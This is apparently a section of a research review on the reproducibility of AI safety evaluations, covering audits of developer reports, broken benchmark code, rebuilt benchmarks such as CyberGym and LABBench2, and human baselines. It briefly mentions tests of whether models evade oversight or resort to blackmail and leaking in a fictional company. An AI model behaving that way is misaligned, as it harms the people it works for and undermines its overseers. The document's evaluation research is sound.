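Reed and colleagues chose companies that already reported more than the rest. Others had published no report for their leading model, or had included too little about chemical and biological tests to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what eight developers had disclosed by November 2025 about tests of their leading models, which gives some idea of what the sample left out.

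DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, three of the eight companies, had disclosed no dangerous-capability tests for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Meta mentioned expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help with weapons in these areas, but gave no details of their scope or method. xAI named the public benchmarks it had used for Grok 4. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed tests of whether their models could do AI research on their own. Auditing all eight with STREAM would almost certainly have produced much lower averages.

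The rule that everything must be in one document can make a developer look less open than it is. The Future of Life Institute found some of Google's details on cybersecurity and AI-research tests in a separate technical report. The methods for Google's tests of stealth, meaning a model's ability to evade oversight, were in a research paper. McCaslin and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that readers should have all the evidence in one place. That makes sense for a standard of clear reporting, but someone trying to reproduce a result would be willing to look in a second document.

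The audit is also dated. It covers models that their developers have since replaced and reports that predate STREAM, so it measures companies' reporting habits rather than their compliance with the standard. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the audit on newer ones. No audit of 2026 reports using STREAM appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the standard has changed what developers disclose.

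### How many claims can an outsider check?

Chaudhury's ICML 2026 paper, *From Claim to Check*, examines whether the public evidence is enough to check individual claims. It covers 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 model developers. The auditor applied a six-field rubric, using only information released alongside the claims. By this standard, 21% of the claims were directly verifiable.

The most common problems were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test, and lack of access to what the developer had tested or used. Ambiguous wording would be easy to miss when counting how many details a report gives. If a company claims that its model gives novices "little" help with a weapon, nobody can check the claim without a definition of "little", even with full information about the prompts.

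Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. The 21% rate corresponds to 13 claims, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 33% (again by Wilson's method). This interval is probably too narrow, because claims from the same document tend to have the same faults. The sample also mixes safety claims with claims about performance and reliability.

A larger audit, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, does separate them. It used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests many models in a standard way.

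| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Both rows of the table use the same scale, so comparing them is more useful than reading either alone. Safety claims had less support than the other claims in the sample. The top row includes the safety claims, so the gap between them and the rest must be larger than the table shows.

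The overall figure is less precise than it seems. Mahule reports an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of claims that were well supported. The simple formula gives almost exactly this interval for 412 independent claims, but these claims came from only 92 documents, so they may not be independent. Most model cards on Hugging Face describe models that anyone can download, and few of these cards resemble the reports that Anthropic or OpenAI publish about dangerous capabilities.

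"Well supported" is also an easier standard to meet than "directly verifiable". A developer can support a claim with a detailed chart of results from a private test, but nobody outside the company can verify it. This may explain much of the difference between 38% and 21%.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest standard in these audits. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about how they build, test and distribute their main model. One indicator is whether a company tests its model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. Another is whether it publishes the code and prompts outsiders would need to reproduce those tests. Further indicators cover outside evaluators and the reproducibility of safeguard tests.

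Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish a wide range of evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its model's training data overlapped with the capability tests, so readers can't rule out that the model had memorised answers.

The overall scores attracted more attention than these findings because the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop is weak evidence that reporting got worse, because the team changed the indicators and made several harder to meet, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team also scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, shared the lowest score of 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points,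 Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5, but the two years' scores were based on different sets of indicators.

The overall score is also a poor guide to safety evaluations. Only five of the 100 indicators are in the index's section on risks, and many of the rest concern training data, computing power and use of the model. IBM came first with 95 points. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36, although their reports on chemical and biological tests were among the most detailed available.

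### Missing from the report, or only from the database?

The largest audit is automated. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database of results from leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers. By June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

For each combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring, the software checks whether the database records two basic settings, the temperature and the model's maximum output length. For tests of agents, it also looks for an evaluation plan and the limits on the run. At least one of these was missing for 48,698 of 50,461 combinations, or 96.5%. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the output limit for 95.6%.

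In 180 cases, a model's developer and a third party both reported its result on the same benchmark. The third parties' entries included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries included 0.0%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the gap in reporting is worse when developers report their own results.

A setting can be missing from the database because the developer never published it or because nobody copied it in. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, treats "every absent field as a claim not made" and does not fill gaps with estimates. This keeps guesses out of the data but does not distinguish between the two cases.

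The database imports records directly from several evaluation programs, and these records can include the settings. Developers' scores may more often be entered as bare numbers from a model report or leaderboard. The average of exactly zero across 180 cases and the absence of agent settings in every case seem to reflect how the data entered the database more than what companies publish. Checking a sample of the developers' original documents by hand could settle the question.

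Another headline finding has this problem more clearly. Ghosh and colleagues report that the median benchmark had only three of 28 documentation fields filled (10.7%). But the database had a detailed descriptive record for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. In the paper's worked example, on GPT-5, benchmarks with such a record scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%. Two thirds of all benchmarks have no such record, so the median benchmark is one of those. The figure therefore mostly reflects how many benchmarks the database has recorded in detail, rather than how well the benchmarks' creators documented them.

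The 96.5% comes from a database of many kinds of public benchmarks, from mathematics to programming, so it is not a rate for safety evaluations specifically. The check also looks for only two settings, so an entry with both would pass even if nobody knew the prompt.

The database gives more convincing evidence on whether separate results agree. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measure for the same model, the results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for how many questions were asked. Others may be mix-ups. For example, two organisations reported 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on one benchmark, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so they may have tested different ones.

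Chance can't explain every case, though. Reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, but the standard error is less than two percentage points at either score. The organisations must have tested the model differently, and readers can't find out how without the test settings.

### Has anyone besides the developer tested the model?

Gaps in a developer's report matter less if outsiders have tested the model themselves. In the same database, results reported only by the developer made up 0.8% of the total for safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% for general benchmarks and 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Readers therefore rarely have to rely on the developer alone for results on public safety tests.

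This probably doesn't extend to the tests that matter most for dangerous capabilities. Anyone can run a public safety benchmark on a released model, but only Anthropic could have reported a score on its private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and such results are unlikely to reach a database built from public sources. Across all categories, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so most of the safety results are probably one outsider's figure that nobody else has checked.

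Outside testers also leave things out of their reports. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine aspects, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The overall average was 0.86. Thirteen of the reports came from developers and seven from third parties: METR, the research group Apollo, and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The individual scores give these averages for the two groups:

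| Aspect | Developers | Third parties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for the chosen methods | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Assumptions | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Limitations | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| What they evaluated | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Access to the model, time and other resources | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| How the evaluators were selected and paid | 0.23 | 0.00 |
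| Review and communication | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| All nine | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Third parties were more open than developers about limitations and the reasons for their methods, though the overall difference is small enough to be due to chance. None of the seven third-party reports explained how the evaluators were selected or paid. Readers need that information most when the evaluator claims to be independent, since developers decide which outsiders get early access to a model. Three developer reports got a point on this item, but mostly for describing their arrangements with human-baseline participants.

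Part of the reason may be that hardly anyone asks for this information. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Eight called for disclosure about how evaluators are selected or paid, and two for disclosure about access and resources.

These scores depend on the raters' judgement, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a three-point scale loses detail. The sample also includes general technical papers, such as those on Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which mainly describe how the developer built the model. Such a paper may score low only because there was no outside evaluator to describe.

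Companies can also reply that counting only what is in their own reports misses information available elsewhere. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with government institutes, so the people best placed to use a detail may have it even if the model report omits it. Outside evaluators also publish some of their work. The government institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 earned 11 of 18 possible points in the *Audit Cards* ratings, compared with eight for OpenAI's own. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before release, has published reports separately from the developers, including one on GPT-5.5.

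The reply is a good argument against treating a low documentation score as proof that nobody checked, but a weaker defence of the omissions themselves. Outsiders usually can't tell which details an institute saw or how long it had to study them, and Reed and colleagues note that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure. A government institute also has a limited staff, whereas any specialist who notices a mistake in a published method can criticise it.

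### Why these rates can't be set beside those for machine-learning papers

It is tempting to compare these percentages with the ones from audits of research papers. But they are shares of very different things:

| Audit | Share of what | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundersen and Kjensmo | Recommended items, averaged over papers | 24% documented |
| Coakley and colleagues | Papers from 2024 | 64% with open code and data |
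| Reed and colleagues | Criteria, taking the best of three reports | 70% at least partly met |
| Chaudhury | Claims | 21% directly verifiable |
| Mahule | Safety claims | 26% well supported |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Combinations of model, benchmark and score type | 3.5% with the basic settings |

The documentation scores of 70% for model reports and 24% for research papers are not directly comparable, because Reed and colleagues combined the best parts of three reports, while Gundersen and Kjensmo averaged over papers. In Google's report, even the best-documented benchmarks met 26% of the criteria that applied to them. That figure also includes partial credit, which Gundersen and Kjensmo did not give.

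The checklists also cover different things, so machine-learning papers and safety evaluations would each do badly on the other's checklist. Audits of machine-learning papers give great weight to open code and data. STREAM's 28 criteria don't include releasing the code or the full set of questions, so a developer could meet all of them and still provide only a description, the R1 level in Gundersen's scheme. The criteria do include a forecast of how future models will perform and a description of the likely attacker, which almost no machine-learning paper would contain.

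The samples differ as well. Gundersen and Kjensmo used peer-reviewed papers from large conferences. Reed and colleagues took three of the most detailed reports they could find, while Mahule's sample came largely from a website where anyone can upload a model. Such differences could easily outweigh any real difference between the two fields.

None of the safety audits included an attempt to reproduce the results, so they have no equivalent to the 63.5% of papers that Raff reproduced.

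No published audit appears to have made a fair comparison between safety evaluations and machine-learning papers. Such a comparison would use a short list of items that matter in both fields, which could include the number of test questions, the exact settings, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and the origin of the baseline. Two raters would apply the list to random samples of research papers and model reports, check appendices and linked documents for both, and publish how often they agreed. They would also record when a developer had withheld something for security reasons, so that this would not count as carelessness. For now, it is more informative to compare the two fields one kind of omission at a time.

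## Does the problem of missing or broken code carry over?

The problem carries over, but unevenly. Researchers who publish safety benchmarks usually release their code, though it often needs repairs before it will run. AI developers release some of their dangerous-capability tests and keep others private, and outsiders can't check whether the private ones work.

### What counts as the code?

Because a safety evaluation starts with a finished model, its code is not training code but everything that turns the model's behaviour into a score:

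| Part | What it does | How a fault can distort the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test items | Set the questions or tasks and define a correct result | A wrong answer key penalises correct answers |
| Runner | Sends the items to the model and collects its output | Long answers get cut off |
| Scaffold | Gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps | A broken tool makes a capable model fail |
| Grader | Decides whether each answer is correct | It accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones |
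| Logs | Record what the model did and how the grader marked it | No direct effect, but without logs a broken tool can look like a weak model |

Faults in the runner are easy to overlook because they are unrelated to the content of the test. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a free runner called Inspect and lists over 200 benchmarks that work with it. One UK AISI fix stopped Inspect from cutting off long answers from Google's Gemini models at an output limit. Two teams testing the same model on the same questions could therefore get different scores because one used an older version of Inspect.

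Developers and institutes have released quite a lot of evaluation material. UK AISI has published Inspect Cyber, a package for building cybersecurity tests for agents. Many published tests are available through Inspect Evals, a public library of evaluations that run on Inspect. Its *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* contains 13 hacking challenges that Google DeepMind published from its own dangerous-capability evaluations. Its *Agentic Misalignment* adapts Anthropic's test of whether a model would resort to blackmail or leak information in a fictional company. Anthropic released the original test under a licence that lets anyone reuse the code. The library's version of *PaperBench*, still unfinished, adapts OpenAI's public test of whether agents can reproduce AI research.

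Fewer papers release their logs. Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, published its code "along with all the details of our runs".

But a developer can run a public benchmark's questions with its own private prompts and scaffold, so the public code may not be the code behind the number in a model report. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined described elicitation in enough detail for a second team with the public code to know how the developer had used it.

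### How much of the released code runs?

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looked for every benchmark paper published between November 2022 and November 2024 on three safety topics. It found 31: 13 on hallucination (false statements by a model), 12 on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and six on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Twenty-seven of them (87%) had an accessible code repository, compared with 168 (44%) of 382 other papers on the same topics.

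The benchmark papers also did better than the machine-learning conference papers in the audits described earlier. That isn't surprising, since people create benchmarks for others to use, whereas researchers can demonstrate a new attack without anyone else rerunning it.

Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run the example scripts in each benchmark repository. They followed the authors' instructions and gave up on code that still didn't run after four hours of setup and debugging. Chu and colleagues kept the better of the two outcomes. Their percentages imply these counts:

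| Outcome | Papers | Share of all 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| Ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
| Did not run | 3 | 10% |
| No public code to run | 7 | 23% |

Chu and colleagues report in their abstract that only 39% of "benchmark repositories" ran without modification, but that is a share of all 31 papers, including four with no repository and three whose repositories contained no code. Among the 24 papers with code, the code ran unmodified for half and eventually for all but three. The 61% of repositories that they say need modifications also includes the papers with no code. Their headline figure for flawless installation guides, 16%, is five papers, or 21% of those with code. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and scripts that looked for files in folders that didn't exist.

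These results are better than the abstract suggests, but the test was easy because a script passed if it ran, whether or not it gave the published score. Chu and colleagues report these trials only for benchmarks, so the 39% can't show whether safety benchmarks have worse code than other papers.

The study found no significant improvement in code quality over time, but it could easily have missed a real one. Only 30 papers had usable dates, including two from the first half of 2023 and three from the second half of 2024.

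The study's biggest limitation here is that it doesn't cover tests of dangerous capabilities. It covers tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, which measure how well a model resists misuse, and tests of hallucination, which measure how often a model gets things wrong. Tests of hacking ability can also need much more software. The full dataset for one of them, CyberGym, takes up 236 gigabytes and includes working copies of old programs.

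### How two repairs can produce two scores

Code can stop working when software it depends on changes. Many benchmarks send questions to models through OpenAI's Python library, and version 1.0.0 replaced the command for requesting an answer. Of the 27 repositories that Chu and colleagues examined, 21 used the library, and six of those had version problems. Four used the old command without specifying a library version that supported it. Two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run all their code.

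One of the two testers fixed these problems by following OpenAI's instructions and rewriting the requests. The other kept the old requests and either added code to translate them or altered the library itself. Both approaches worked, and researchers who used either could truthfully report that they had run the benchmark.

Two repairs of the same code could produce different scores. For example, if the original code set the temperature to zero and one repair accidentally dropped that setting, the model's answers would vary more between runs. Or one repair might record a failed request as an empty answer, while the other stopped with an error message. A jailbreak benchmark might count the empty answer as a refusal, which would make the model look safer than it is.

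Chu and colleagues did not compare the scores from the two repairs, so they showed only that the code diverged. They cite reports from users that different versions of the library can give very different answers to the same prompt with the same random seed. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) tests a related problem in a more controlled way, comparing programs that load a model and generate its answers while keeping the models and benchmarks the same. The choice of program affected scores more on factual benchmarks than on tests of bias, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the model.

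Benchmark authors could prevent many of these problems by listing the exact version of every library they used. They could also distribute the code in a container, which packages a program with the software it needs, but only one repository in the study offered this.

### What happens when someone rebuilds a benchmark?

The maintainers of Inspect Evals have rebuilt dozens of published benchmarks. According to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the library began in 2024 with contributions from UK AISI, the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, and the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the library's first eight months, in which it grew to more than 70 evaluations.

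Contributors had to show that their version gave results within 5% of the original, or investigate why it didn't. Such investigations were "fairly common" because authors had not published details such as the temperature or the exact version of the model service. Abbas and colleagues also mention bugs in the original code. They don't say how many benchmarks missed the 5% margin, so there is no success rate to compare with those for machine-learning papers.

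The check is also rough. To save money, contributors often ran only a random sample of the questions, limited to $100 or 10–20% of the data. With 100 questions, a score near 50% and a margin of five points, a perfect copy would fall outside the margin by chance roughly three times in ten.

Some of the library's pages give the original and new scores side by side. The table combines figures from the Inspect Evals pages for *CyberGym*, *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* and *LABBench2*, which covers biology research. The standard error for CyberGym comes from the simple formula, and the other standard errors come from the pages.

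| Benchmark | Model | Original score | New score | Standard error of new score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 11.6% | 0.8 points |
| 3CB | GPT-4o | 73% | 81.8% | 11.6 points |
| LABBench2: literature | GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 79.9% | 3.2 points |
| LABBench2: databases | GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 5.8% | 2.5 points |
| LABBench2: cloning | GPT-5.2 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 12.5 points |
| LABBench2: figures | GPT-5.2 | 56.4% | 52.5% | 5.0 points |
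| LABBench2: sequences | GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 11.5% | 2.3 points |
| LABBench2: protocols | GPT-5.2 | 41.6% | 44.7% | 4.5 points |

All six LABBench2 scores are within one standard error of the original, so a careful team can reproduce results closely when the questions and code are public. The gap for 3CB is only one task out of 11, though it looks large. The maintainers warn that the two scores are not directly comparable, because their version uses different prompts and a different way for the model to communicate with the test.

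The CyberGym gap is only 2.2 points, but the model succeeded almost a quarter more often. With 1,507 tasks, chance is a less likely explanation. The original figure comes from the best of several agents, while the new version uses a different agent with no internet access. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Rebuilding a benchmark can also introduce new bugs. In April 2026 the maintainers discovered that their version of CyberGym had been testing the wrong submission from the model, and they declared all earlier results invalid. In May they fixed their version of 3CB, which had treated a limit on the model's turns as a limit on how many answers it could submit. Users could learn about both problems from the library's published change history. The maintainers now ask anyone who reports a problem to upload the logs.

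A rebuilt version may also be incomplete. The Inspect Evals version of *Cybench* omits one of the original 40 challenges because its licence was incompatible. The library's version of a situational awareness test has only five of 16 tasks. A score from either may be reported under the original benchmark's name even though the test is different.

Model refusals further complicate biology tests. GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 cloning questions in LABBench2 on biosecurity grounds. It got four right, or 29% of the total but about half of those it attempted. The grading model also refused to mark nine of the 168 literature questions, and the maintainers left those out of the score. Another team using a grader that refused fewer questions would be scoring a slightly different set.

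### Code that works can still mismeasure

CyberGym is a test that outsiders could run and still misread. An agent gets a description of a known flaw in an old version of a program and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The grader accepts any input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. When *CyberGym* first appeared, the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim over 90%.

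In November 2026, Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, published an audit of all 1,507 tasks. For each task they compared the description, the repair and both versions of the program with the crash report for the original flaw. They labelled 338 tasks, or 22.4%, as inconsistent:

| Problem | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| The repaired program still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 |
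| The description and the repair both concern a different flaw | 110 |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 |
| Only the listed repair is wrong | 9 |

Two runs of the same language model classified each task. They agreed on 1,400, and human experts decided the other 107. Reviewers who couldn't see the labels then checked 90 of the 1,400 and changed two labels, both of which had wrongly marked a sound task as inconsistent. This is reasonable support for the overall picture, but both runs could have made the same mistakes because they used the same model. Ding and Wu do not treat 338 as a certified count.

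A model can still pass some inconsistent tasks. When Ding and Wu ran the model GLM-5.3 on the whole benchmark, it passed 69% of the inconsistent tasks and 90% of the others. They also checked whether each accepted input had triggered the intended flaw. In 89 cases it seemed to have triggered a different one, and in ten there was too little evidence to tell. Excluding all 99 would lower the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. No one has independently validated these judgements, most of which came from a language model or an automatic comparison of crash reports.

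The stricter score is not necessarily better for a safety assessment. An agent that crashes a program through the wrong flaw fails the task but has still found a real flaw, which is arguably more worrying. Some errors also make a model look weaker than it is. If the repaired program still contains part of the original flaw, a correct input may crash both versions, and the grader will reject it. The grader rejected 20 inputs that seemed to trigger the intended flaw, though Ding and Wu did not establish how many rejections were mistakes.

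The CyberGym team had already found 18 incomplete repairs and updated the affected programs. Ding and Wu flagged 217 tasks in which the repaired version seemed to keep at least part of the original flaw. They could look for these problems only because the tasks, programs and grading rule were public.

Outsiders have found flaws in other public tests too. Thomson, a researcher in the MATS training programme, found one in the graders built into Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test. This also happens outside safety research. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, a 2026 paper on automated auditing, describes 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. Some made tasks unsolvable, and others led the grader to reject correct solutions. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12.

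Reproducing a published score can leave a problem in the code undetected. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, studied a simulation that scores programs on how well they defend a computer network. They reran the two leading programs and got scores of −191 and −131, close to the published −194 and −130. But they found that the simulator deducts a point whenever a program orders it to restore a machine, even if the simulator then discards the order. The documentation's scoring tables omit this deduction, which accounted for 41% of the points one program lost.

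### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders can't do this kind of audit on a private test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes results from 33 private questions about biological weapons, but no example question. Reed and colleagues point out that readers therefore can't tell whether the questions require the model to recall facts or to make plans, or whether a general summary would earn a mark.

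Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with any dangerous details removed, as OpenAI has done before. Readers would see what kind of ability the score represents, but not whether the other 32 questions were sound. On a test this short, one wrong answer key can change the score by three percentage points.

Some benchmark creators publish most of their questions and keep the rest private. The Inspect Evals version of *LAB-Bench* uses a public dataset slightly smaller than the one used by the benchmark's creator, the research organisation FutureHouse. Outsiders can check the public questions for mistakes, and a model that does much better on them than on the private questions may have memorised the public ones. Publishing most of the questions works less well when they are about weapons, because the developer's main concern may be that a person could learn from them.

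## Does the problem of missing or weak baselines carry over?

Missing and weak baselines are both problems in safety evaluations too. A weak baseline in a machine-learning paper makes a new method look better than it is, whereas a weak human baseline in a safety evaluation makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Without a baseline, readers can't tell what a safety evaluation's score means.

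### How older methods caught up with newer ones

Researchers who propose a new method usually tune it more carefully than the competing methods. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined how this had affected research on systems that suggest films, products or other items to users. They searched six conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed neural networks for the standard version of this task. They could get working code and suitable data for 12 of them.

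The team kept each paper's data, test procedure and accuracy measures, but added up to 13 older methods and tried 50 combinations of settings for each. In eight of the 12 cases, the new method performed worse than very simple ones, such as recommending whatever users with similar tastes had liked. When the comparison also included older machine-learning methods, such as linear models, only one neural method clearly outperformed the rest, and only on one of its datasets.

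Comparing a neural method with up to 13 older ones gave the older methods many chances to win, which could exaggerate a close result. But some of the neural methods' losses were not close. SpectralCF did well only on a dataset that the method's authors had split into training and test data in an unusual way. With a random split of the same data, it did worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

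In language modelling, uneven tuning had reversed a ranking of model designs. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a design from 1997, with two newer designs, and tuned all three with the same automatic program. The table gives the perplexity of models of similar size on a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

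| Design | Earlier published result | After retuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS (a design found by automated search) | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. They thought the most likely explanation was that the Recurrent Highway Network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. The LSTM also won on a second dataset, but on a third the designs performed almost equally well.

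Later papers can also reuse a weak baseline. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Many papers had reported improvements of over 100% on contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Most of that advantage disappeared when Musgrave and colleagues tested contrastive loss and 13 alternatives with the same network and tuning procedure. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour was of the same class.

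| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old method's low scores to a 2016 paper that implemented it badly. Later researchers kept citing those scores instead of running the method themselves.

Three subfields are too few to estimate a rate for machine learning as a whole, but the problem has not gone away. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in their audit of the social network X's published recommendation code, cite later work by Hidasi and Czapp in which results depended materially on whose version of a baseline researchers used. McCaslin and colleagues cite a similar case in which companies promoted new models by comparing them with competitors' outdated scores.

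### From a score to a statement about risk

Safety reports use four main kinds of baseline, which support different conclusions:

| Comparison | Possible conclusion | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | The model does better or worse than a specialist on this test | A model that is worse than an expert could still help a novice |
| Novices without the model | The model makes novices more capable | Trials are slow and often small |
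| Earlier models | The new model adds little risk | Small increases add up over many releases |
| Fixed threshold | The score has reached a level of concern | The level may be arbitrary |

Reed and colleagues suggest that a score below expert level can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk, but this seems too lenient. Experts averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1. A model that scored 20% would fall below the threshold, but someone with no training in virology would probably score much lower and could learn a lot from the model.

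A trial can measure this benefit more directly by comparing novices who use the model with novices who use only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. The two groups need to be similar at the start. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants' previous laboratory experience averaged 4.3 points in one group and 4.6 in the other, on a 30-point scale.

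Some trials compare the new model with another model instead. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-participant trial that tested whether Beam gave novices more help than an existing model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This is a reasonable way to estimate what Beam's release would add to existing risks, but it can't show how much help either model adds beyond what a search engine provides.

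The Beam result was not statistically significant, but the trial was so small that this is only weak reassurance. Suppose ten people used each model, and six succeeded with the new one but only two with the old one. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 17% of the time, so even a tripling of the success rate would not count as significant. The developer appropriately treated the trial as only one piece of evidence.

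Comparisons with earlier models are easy to make and useful for assessing a new release. But McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the last one while the absolute level of ability becomes worrying. If six successive models each gained five points, no single report would show a large change, but the total gain would be 30 points.

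These comparisons can also depend on small details of the software. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic did not consider such differences meaningful, and both models scored more than twice as high as the experts in either version.

A fixed threshold avoids ratcheting, but someone has to justify it. Anthropic treats a score above 80% as notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87%. Readers can learn little from the 81% unless they know why the threshold is 80% rather than 70% or 90%. One option in STREAM is to ask a panel of experts which scores would worry them and to report how they decided.

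### What human scores added to the Gemini 2.5 Pro results

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them had reached a worrying level.

Reed and colleagues redrew the chart to include expert scores from three published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. All three studies had come out by April 2025, and Google's report appeared at the end of June, so Google could have included these scores without testing anyone itself.

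Matching experts on a set of questions rules out the simple argument that a model poses little risk because it knows less than a specialist. Any claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro posed little risk would have needed other support. However, matching experts does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

In one of the six comparisons, the model and the experts took different versions of the test, as Reed and colleagues note beneath their chart. On the virology test, the model had to choose a single correct answer, while the experts had the harder task of identifying every correct answer. The model's reported lead on that test is therefore too large.

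The scores of OpenAI's models give some idea of how much the format matters. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If experts gained as many percentage points from the easier format as these models did, their average would rise from 22% to between 37% and 46%. This estimate is rough because people may benefit more or less than models, and the easier version also had slightly different questions. The scores also show a problem with using an earlier model as the baseline, since o3 seemed no better than o1 on the easier version.

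A similar mismatch affects *CogArena* (2026), which tests AI agents on psychology experiments and takes most of its human baselines from published studies. For one visual task, its images are probably easier to recognise than the photographs in the original study. People would probably score higher on the new images, so using the original human score makes the agents look better relative to people than they should. Borrowing a human score saves money, but it can repeat the mistake that Musgrave and colleagues found, where researchers copied a number without checking that it suited their test.

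### Recruiting, paying and describing the experts

STREAM has three criteria for reports with a human baseline. To earn partial credit on all three, a developer must state how many people took part, their qualifications and scores, how much time they had, and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires details of how the developer recruited and motivated them, how long they actually spent, how uncertain their scores are, and how their test differed from the model's.

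McCaslin and colleagues take many of their reasons for these criteria from work on human baselines by K. Wei and colleagues (2025). They cite it to support the claims that samples are often too small, that recruitment can favour certain kinds of people, and that evaluators sometimes shorten the test for human participants to save money. They also cite its complaint that model reports may describe a score as above the human average without specifying which humans. For example, a "biology expert" could be a virologist or a botanist who has never worked with viruses.

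Sample size matters because a human average has its own margin of error. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 15 experts has a standard error of about 5 points, and with five experts it is about 9. A developer could test its model thousands of times and still not know whether the model was better than the typical expert.

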